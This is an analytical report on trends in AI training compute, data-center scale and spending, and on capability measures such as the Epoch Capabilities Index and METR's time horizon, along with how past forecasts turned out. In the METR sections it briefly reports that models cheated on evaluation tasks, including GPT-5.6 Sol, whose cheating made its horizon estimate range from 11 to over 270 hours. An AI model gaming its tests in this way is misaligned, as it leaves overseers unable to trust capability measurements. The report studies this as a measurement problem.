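OpenAI counted compute per model in 2018 because it expected this number to track how powerful the best models were. Companies have since found other uses for their chips, including reinforcement learning, which was once a small addition to pretraining but is now a major use of compute. At the launch of Grok 4, xAI showed charts in which reinforcement learning took about as much compute as pretraining.

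Growth in reinforcement learning can keep total training compute rising while pretraining compute stays flat. If reinforcement learning goes from almost nothing to half of the total, the total roughly doubles. After that, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total for long, because it already makes up so much of it.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that companies want to be sure they have the right algorithm before committing to a long and costly run. The same article notes that Grok 4 didn't seem markedly better than smaller rivals, despite training on more data than any earlier model.

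Inference (running finished models for users) took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, a larger share than in 2024. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce them. Chips can't be used for training while they are serving users.

Total compute has grown even when the largest run has not. OpenAI's capacity rose from the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or about fourfold a year. Slower growth in the largest run could therefore reflect how companies choose to use their chips, a choice they can reverse, rather than a shortage of chips.

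### Data centers

Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. xAI's Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle reached 300,000 in June 2025, and Meta's Prometheus reached 760,000 in May 2026.

The five months after Epoch AI published this finding provide a small test of it. The fitted line implies about 1.35 million H100 equivalents by early November. The largest known site at that point, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had an estimated 1.5 million, slightly ahead of the trend.

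The trend looks harder to sustain after that. The next planned record in Epoch AI's June list was a Google site with 2 million in October 2027, about half the trend line's value for that date. Meta's Hyperion would reach 3.7 million in January 2028, when the trend line is above 5 million. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so most of the possible record holders for early 2028 should already be under construction. But companies can expand existing sites faster than planned, as happened with Colossus 2, which Epoch AI had expected to reach 1.1 million in July.

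The record for computing power at a single site is also only a rough guide to the size of training runs. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 GPUs were probably equivalent to around 250,000 H100s, a sixth of what Colossus 2 has. Companies can train one model across several sites, too.

### What drives the growth

Most of the growth comes from rising spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5-fold a year, and that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth. If budgets stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute would grow by only about 50 percent a year, roughly the rate before 2010.

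Longer training runs have contributed as well, and their cost is part of the 3.5-fold figure. But there is a natural limit to how long a run should last. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date and can't change its chips or methods once training begins. Starting earlier gives it more time but worse equipment. If the resources available at the start improve at a continuous yearly rate of g, a run lasting L years achieves a result proportional to

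L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. If only chips improve, at 49 percent a year, then g is 0.40 and the best length is 30 months. If the budget for chips also triples each year, it falls to 8 months. Adding a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, about what earlier estimates for language models imply, reduces it to less than 5 months.

GPT-6 Astra was probably close to this limit. If each of its 100,000 GPUs could perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40 percent of that speed, 10^27 operations would have taken about four months. Developers can relax the limit somewhat by adding chips or changing methods partway through, but they can't expect much more growth from longer runs while everything else is improving so quickly.

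### What could end it

Chip supply has been growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth in newly sold capacity has already slowed to about 2.5-fold a year, and if it stays there, growth in the total will slow toward the same rate. If the largest run grows fivefold each year without taking longer, its share of the world's capacity has to rise by about half each year now, and would eventually have to double each year if sales growth stays at 2.5-fold.

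The largest training run can outgrow the total supply of AI compute for a while. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025, and each company uses just part of its share for its largest run. Supply can also jump. The total computing power of the Google TPU chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But no company can use more than 100 percent of the world's chips, so the largest run can't outgrow supply indefinitely.

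Limits on power supply cause local delays. In January 2019, the AI supercomputer with the highest power demand drew 13 megawatts. By mid-2025, Colossus drew 280 megawatts and ran on mobile generators because the local grid could not supply enough, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. The Information reported that Oracle has talked of as many as 20 buildings at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, but that the grid operator could supply only eight until new transmission lines were ready. Transformers were so hard to get that OpenAI almost considered assembling its own.

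So far, companies have found ways around such problems. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes the Abilene project's plan to start with its own gas generators. OpenAI's total power capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. But according to an Epoch AI study quoted by Human Progress, the largest supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts if trends continued, nearly five times OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025.

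Finance may matter most, since spending drives most of the growth in training compute. The most expensive cluster in June 2022 cost about $200 million, and the most expensive one three years later cost over $7 billion. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

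The main argument that this growth can continue is that revenue has been growing at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used this reasoning to project a $200 billion cluster by 2030, with slower growth after that. In its pessimistic scenario, progress is disappointing and the largest cluster costs about $30 billion.

The large cloud companies may already be near the limit of what their own earnings can fund. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Investors have been willing to lend them the difference, but growth then depends on investors' confidence as well as on customers. A loss of confidence could slow spending within a year or two, much faster than plans for chip factories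 or power plants usually change.

### How well the claimed rates held up

The fairest way to test a claimed growth rate is to project it forward from the largest training run known when the claim was made and compare the projection with later runs.

| Claimed rate | Starting point | Later run | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-month doubling (2018) | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 10^29 | 2 × 10^25 | Over 5,000 times too high |
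| 9.9-month doubling, large-scale models (2022) | Record in early 2022 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 28 times too low |
| 5.6-month doubling, all models (2022) | Record in early 2022 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 3 times too low |
| 4- to 5-fold a year (2024) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 4.5 to 6.4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | About right |
| 4- to 5-fold a year (2024) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 2.3 to 4.2 × 10^27 | Nearly 10^27 | 2 to 4 times too high |

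The two worst forecasts came from fits to a few very large models over a short period. Rates based on broader data and longer periods did much better, even for the largest runs. This supports using a broad sample to estimate the slope, although five comparisons, several of which share data, can't establish a rule.

Training compute has grown much faster than it did before 2010 for about fourteen years, despite a pause of more than two years at the frontier, so this faster growth easily qualifies as a durable trend. A claim of fivefold growth a year has a much shorter record. It fit the data well for about a year and a half after Epoch AI published its 2024 estimate, but may now be too high. This matters for long forecasts because five years of fivefold annual growth gives about 13 times as much compute as five years of threefold growth.

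The growth of training compute is also a poor guide to most other trends in machine learning. A company with enough money and chips can choose to train a larger model, but it can't ensure that a new kind of attention will work. The record since 2010 mainly shows that companies were willing to keep raising their budgets from a very low starting point. Forecasting training compute therefore largely means forecasting spending, which no longer starts from a low base.

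## Benchmark scores as trend lines

Training compute measures what companies put into a model, but forecasting what AI will be able to do requires a measure of the result, usually benchmark scores. A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress, so researchers have built longer measures by combining many benchmarks or tasks. The best known are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Both have risen faster since 2024, but they are a poor guide to how well models do messier, everyday work.

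### Why one benchmark makes a short trend line

While a test is too hard, every model scores near zero. Once it is too easy, every model scores near 100 percent. In between, scores can climb very quickly, so a chart of scores over time is usually an S-curve, even if the models' underlying ability rises at a constant rate. The standard formula is the logistic function,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where x is the gap between a model's ability and the difficulty of the test. Raising x from −3 to −2 moves the score from 5 to 12 percent. Raising it from 0 to 1 moves the score from 50 to 73 percent, and raising it from 3 to 4 only moves the score from 95 to 98 percent.

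FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI runs, shows how quickly models can saturate a benchmark. When its hardest level, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the level saturated.

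Those two scores correspond to x values of about −2.9 and 3.7. If x had risen steadily over the 14 months, the score would have been 12 percent after two months. A straight line through 5 and 12 percent would have predicted 54 percent by September 2026, far too low. The score would also have spent less than six months between 20 and 80 percent, the range in which a test separates models best. Few new models come out in that time, so a forecaster would have had little data to estimate a trend from.

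In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Even then, many benchmarks quickly approached saturation, and progress on some tasks came in unforeseen bursts. Many others were never widely used, so they could not provide a trend either.

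### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. The ECI applies it to whole benchmarks, using the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A program searches for the values of C, D and a that bring the expected scores closest to the real ones. The table shows the scores the formula gives for three invented benchmarks, each with a = 0.2.

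| Model's capability | Easy benchmark (D = 130) | Medium benchmark (D = 145) | Hard benchmark (D = 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 5% | Under 1% |
| 140 | 88% | 27% | 2% |
| 150 | 98% | 73% | 12% |
| 160 | Over 99% | 95% | 50% |

The easy benchmark hardly distinguishes the two strongest models, and the hard one hardly distinguishes the two weakest. The medium benchmark links the other two on a single scale. A new benchmark can therefore extend the scale upward, as long as enough models have been tested on both it and an older one.

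Shifting or stretching the whole scale would fit the scores equally well, so the formula doesn't determine the zero point or the size of a point. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Twenty points is therefore the gap between the best models of June 2024 and August 2025.

Estimates for leading models are fairly precise. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162.5, with a 90 percent range of 159 to 166. Adding new results to the index can change old estimates, but the changes have been small for leading models. Gemini 3 Pro moved by less than a point between two versions of the data, while Phi-1.5, a small model from 2023, rose by almost 6.

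### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long humans take to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, using three sets of tasks that test skills needed for research or software engineering.

METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and times them on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task, checks for cheating, and fits the curve

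chance of success = σ(b × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b is how quickly the chance of success falls each time the length doubles. Suppose h is two hours and b is 0.6. The model then has a 65 percent chance on a one-hour task and a 35 percent chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is only 24 minutes.

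A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The hired professionals were new to each project, so the measured times are closer to those of a new employee than to those of someone who knows the work well.

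METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely the resulting chart has spread. It also reports that the AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

### Eight curves and four measures

METR's trend line assumes a constant doubling time, but other curves might predict better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine learning problems. In the formulas below, t is time and the other letters are parameters fitted to the data.

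| Curve | Formula | How progress changes |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Constant pace within each group |
| Piecewise linear | a + bt, with at most one bend | Pace may change once |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Speeds up slightly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by a fixed amount each year |
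| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Speeds up by an amount that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Pace rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

The researchers compared the curves using expanding-window validation, a form of hindcast. They fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its errors on later models, added one more observation and repeated the process. The first test used data up to June 2024 for the ECI and up to January 2025 for WeirdML. Before comparing the curves, they chose the average error over the following six months as their main measure, so they couldn't pick the period that gave the most interesting result. Six months was a compromise, because the data covered too little time to test much longer forecasts.

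They also prepared the data in four ways. One version included only models that set a record, for instance, and another filled in daily values between records so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress. Finally, they removed individual models or blocks of data to see whether a different curve would fit best.

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have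 missed a change.

The reasoning split, which gives reasoning models their own trend line, relied on knowing that they would become an important group, which no real forecaster knew in early 2024. Its success is good evidence that progress changed when these models appeared, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the change.

The contest also couldn't identify the right curve for a long forecast, because several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure. Suppose the ECI is rising by 14 points a year. If that pace increased by 3 points each year, the index would be less than half a point above the straight line after six months, but more than 37 points above it after five years, almost twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

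### How much did the ECI speed up?

Epoch AI has published two pairs of growth rates for the ECI. It first looked for a date when the trend changed and found a 90 percent acceleration in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. It later sorted models by type instead and found growth of 6 points a year for models without reasoning training and 14 for reasoning models.

The faster rates are nearly the same because they come from mostly the same models. The date-based rate is slightly higher, probably because it includes the switch to reasoning models as well as their later progress. When o1-mini came out in September 2024, it scored 6.6 points more than the best earlier model. When the models are split by type, this jump is a gap between the two lines and doesn't make either line steeper.

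The slower rates differ because they cover different periods. The date-based analysis goes back to 2022, so it includes the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was about 7 points in a year. The line for non-reasoning models starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. Almost a year later, the best non-reasoning model, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-4.

Non-reasoning models gained 11 points in the following year, 3.5 of them before the first reasoning models appeared. The average of 6 points a year hides this change of pace. These gains suggest that reasoning training wasn't the only cause of the acceleration, but the evidence is thin. GPT-4's score has a 90 percent range of 121 to 130, so the apparent standstill in 2023 could be partly measurement error. Epoch AI also notes that companies started using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more compute per answer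 at around the same time. With so few leading models, it is hard to separate these causes or date the change precisely. METR's time horizon showed a smaller acceleration, of 40 percent, in October 2024.

Later models offer a test of the faster rate. The best model of December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 155.1. At 15 points a year, the record would have reached 162.5 by 9 June 2026, exactly what Claude Fable 5 scored that day. At 8 points a year, it would have reached only 159.0, just below the 90 percent range for Fable 5's score. The faster rate therefore fits the new data, but half a year is a short time, and an exact match is partly luck.

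### What happened when METR changed its tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228. The team added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, often because a description was confusing or because models could cheat. It also increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 and switched to different software for running the agents.

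| Models included | Doubling time, old version | Doubling time, new version | Growth per year, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time since 2023 became about a fifth shorter because the new version lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57 and 35 percent, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent. Most of the difference came from the choice of tasks and from chance variation between runs. The change of software had relatively little effect. When METR ran the old tasks on both the old and new software, some models did better on one and some on the other.

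The new doubling time is barely within the old 95 percent range of 129 to 211 days. That range estimates how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Most of the tasks stayed the same, so the result should have changed less. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers the new set better overall.

The long-run doubling time hardly changed, but this doesn't independently confirm the earlier result, because METR reused its old estimates for the early models (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) instead of re-testing them. Changes to the estimates for recent models also have less effect on the trend over such a long period. An 11 percent increase for the latest model is only about a seventh of one doubling, and the whole trend contains more than ten.

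The choice of starting date changes the growth rate much more than the revision did. Growth since 2024 is almost five times as large per year as growth since 2019. METR gives no error range for the period since 2024, which has the fewest models to fit.

### How sensitive is the time horizon?

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines METR's estimates of how long people take to complete tasks. METR treats these estimates as exact, although some come from few attempts and some are guesses because nobody succeeded. Including failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in these estimates as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

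Yet no variation changed the doubling time by more than 10 percent. An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if errors differed between short and long tasks, for example because METR assigned better professionals to the harder ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this. Such a difference could matter because METR measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January version and estimated the rest.

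The formula also assumes that each doubling in length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead fitted a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost steadily with each doubling. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

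This might explain part of the acceleration in 2024. In METR's new version, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in February 2025. The horizon doubled about every 80 days, but mostly in the range where extra length added little difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling time of about 113 days. That is slower, but still much faster than the long-run figure of 196 days, so the uneven scale can't explain all of the acceleration.

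By early 2026, the bigger problem was that too few tasks were hard enough. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) had forecast much slower progress for the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she treats the estimate as only approximate because the benchmark was nearly saturated. The range covers 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the rate since 2023.

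### Longer tasks and tests of judgment

METR responded in November 2026 with a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. This is between the January estimates of 4.3 months for the trend since 2023 and 2.9 months for the trend since 2024. The fast growth therefore continued on harder tasks, although, as in January, changing the tasks can also change the measured rate.

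METR also tested models' judgment in the update. Models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored, and in a separate test graded philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the researchers found none of the evaluations useful and that models graded the arguments less well than people did.

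Models did improve at designing evaluations. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the report that none of the designs was useful, unless a design could meet METR's bar without being useful. Two broad ratings a year apart also aren't enough to calculate a growth rate. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

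The difference between the two kinds of task probably comes partly from how companies train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration mostly cover these subjects. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a recent speedup that also concerns clearly defined tasks. The evidence for faster progress is therefore strongest where answers are easiest to check.

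### Does capability have a unit?

Some critics argue that benchmark results can rank models but can't show how far apart they are. A gain of ten points may matter a lot in one application and hardly at all in another. A system that makes scientific breakthroughs could be very valuable even with a low success rate, but a system that drives a car successfully 95 percent of the time is useless, and nearly all the value comes from the last few percent.

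This makes the shape of a trend partly a matter of choice. The ECI rises in a straight line by about 14 points a year. If Epoch AI instead published 2^(ECI/10), which ranks every model in the same order, the same progress would appear as exponential growth of about 2.6-fold a year. One could even label each level of capability with the date a model first reached it. Measured progress would then always be one year per year, so it could never speed up or slow down.

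The existing scales aren't arbitrary, though. On the ECI, a gain of a given size always multiplies a model's odds on a particular benchmark by the same factor. Time horizons are in hours of human work, which people can understand and price. But equal steps on one scale can be unequal on the other. Fithian found that a tenfold increase in task length can be a large or small step in difficulty, depending on where it starts.

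Some comparisons don't need a unit. o1-mini scored 136.6 on the ECI in September 2024, and no non-reasoning model matched it until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. That lead in time would be the same on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. Likewise, a forecast that a model will pass a particular test by a certain date is right or wrong whatever the scale. The lack of a unit is a much more serious problem for claims that general capability is growing exponentially, or for extrapolations to abilities that no current benchmark tests.

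### Company data on real work

Another check on these trends is how often AI completes the work people actually give it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Since METR hasn't measured every model, Naam estimated the missing time horizons from ECI scores. At 80 percent success, these estimates were 33 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times the horizon at Google.

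Those ratios compare the same models. Naam also estimated that the best model on 1 September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure for OpenAI and 177 times the figure for Google. This implies that AI could reliably complete real tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

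OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents completed research tasks without anyone stepping in. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's formula to those rates, with each range replaced by its geometric midpoint.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
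| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies, and it hardly grew in seven months. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than its long-run figure of about 6.5 months. Naam's claim that real-world progress is much slower than the forecasts therefore depends heavily on which success rate is used. The 80% figures are also less certain, since they extrapolate to tasks much shorter than the ones in the table.

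A high success rate is a reasonable standard for work that nobody will check, and METR itself reports 80% horizons. On real work, however, the 80% horizon is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length, such as those caused by a vague request or a missing password. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. If 15% of tasks of every length are then made impossible, the 50% horizon falls by about a third, to 2 hours 39 minutes, while the 80% horizon falls by four-fifths, to 10 minutes. Naam responds to this objection in an addendum, but nobody can tell from OpenAI's two success rates alone how many tasks were impossible.

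Part of the gap may also come from whose time is counted. A researcher who knows a project might need one hour for a task that would take METR's hired professionals several, so the task would count as longer on METR's scale and a model's horizon would look longer. Naam's 26.7-hour estimate is also an extrapolation into a range where METR considered its own measurements unreliable.

The growth in OpenAI's success rates is also hard to interpret, because researchers changed what they delegated. The rates overstate how much the models improved if researchers learned which tasks agents do well, and understate it if they started delegating harder work of the same length. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" able to do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October figures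 show that agents still failed on most tasks of four to eight hours, so being able to do some tasks of a given length is very different from doing them reliably.

Other tests support Naam's main point that benchmarks overstate performance on real work. METR (2025) gave agents 18 real issues from two large software projects, which had taken the maintainers 20 minutes to four hours each. Agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

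The level of METR's trend line is therefore a poor estimate of what AI can do unaided in a real job, and may need adjusting by a factor of ten or more when high reliability is required. The evidence that the line's growth rate is also wrong is weaker, because it covers only a few months and whether the rate looks wrong depends on the success rate and the mix of tasks.

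## How forecasts that relied on trends, or on their ending, turned out

A forecast published in advance tests a method more rigorously than fitting a curve to past scores, because nobody can adjust the forecast to fit the results. Only a few dated, numerical forecasts about AI have reached their target dates. Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores more often than they have overestimated them, but some who expected trends to speed up sharply guessed too high. The broadest claims in late 2024 that progress had stalled were less accurate than most extrapolations.

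### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published her predictions for 2026 on 14 January. The longest time horizon METR had measured by then was that of Claude Opus 4.5. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reports an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the record would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up recently. She gave a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40.

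These figures are easier to compare with METR's trend lines when converted to doubling times. The table assumes a starting time horizon of 5 hours in late November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out.

| Horizon at the end of 2026 | Place in Cotra's forecasts | Doubling time required |
|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | 20th percentile | 8.3 months |
| 24 hours | Median | 5.8 months |
| 40 hours | 80th percentile | 4.4 months |
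| 100 hours | Lower end of her revised guess in March | 3.1 months |

Two weeks after Cotra's forecast, METR released its revised task set, on which the doubling time since 2023 was 4.3 months. If that trend continued, the year-end value would be at about the 80th percentile of the forecast.

In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In doublings, that was already more than halfway from 5 hours to 24, with ten months left. Because the estimate was so imprecise, Cotra put more weight on the individual tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. By March she no longer thought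 it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that their horizon would be more than 100 hours by then.

Cotra also had a more speculative reason. Teams routinely divide month-long projects, even though a one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to divide among several people. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, since someone still has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it.

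The outcome of Cotra's forecast is hard to determine. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set take people 16 hours or more. In June, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. The first figure is below Cotra's 20th percentile and the other two are above her 80th. METR considered none of them robust.

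In November, Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of about 3.6 months on the longer tasks METR had added. At that rate, a horizon of 5 hours in November 2025 would reach a little over 60 hours by the end of 2026. This is a projection, not a measurement of any model, but it suggests that Cotra's January forecast was too low and her March guess too high. Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours for September is also above Cotra's January median, even though it uses an 80 percent success rate, a harder standard than Cotra's.

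ErnestScribbler found that the horizons may be off by a factor of 2.3, which is larger than the gap between Cotra's median and her 80th percentile. But such an error would probably have shifted her starting point too, so it matters less for the growth she predicted.

Cotra's main mistake was staying close to the long-run rate. On METR's old task set, horizons had doubled every 3.6 months since 2024, and extending that rate would also have given a little over 60 hours. In forecasts of training compute, by contrast, a steep slope fitted to a few recent models did far worse than a longer and broader average. Always fitting trends to long periods, or always to short ones, would therefore have failed in one of the two cases.

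In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), two of the three forecasters cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. They cited METR's revised trend and the newest models, which had continued the fast pace seen since 2024.

### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

The largest errors came from forecasts made before ChatGPT. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. The best model then scored about 7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3 percent, a level they had not expected until about 2025. They came closer on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, predicting 57.1 percent when the result was 67.5 percent. They were slightly too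 optimistic about how well image classifiers would resist deliberate tampering.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. Some were specialists in the relevant subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to outcomes that later occurred.

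| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups' forecasts were too low on all four questions, and the people with the best general forecasting record did worst. But the questions are closely related. Someone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have missed all four, so the four misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

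The same participants were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million.

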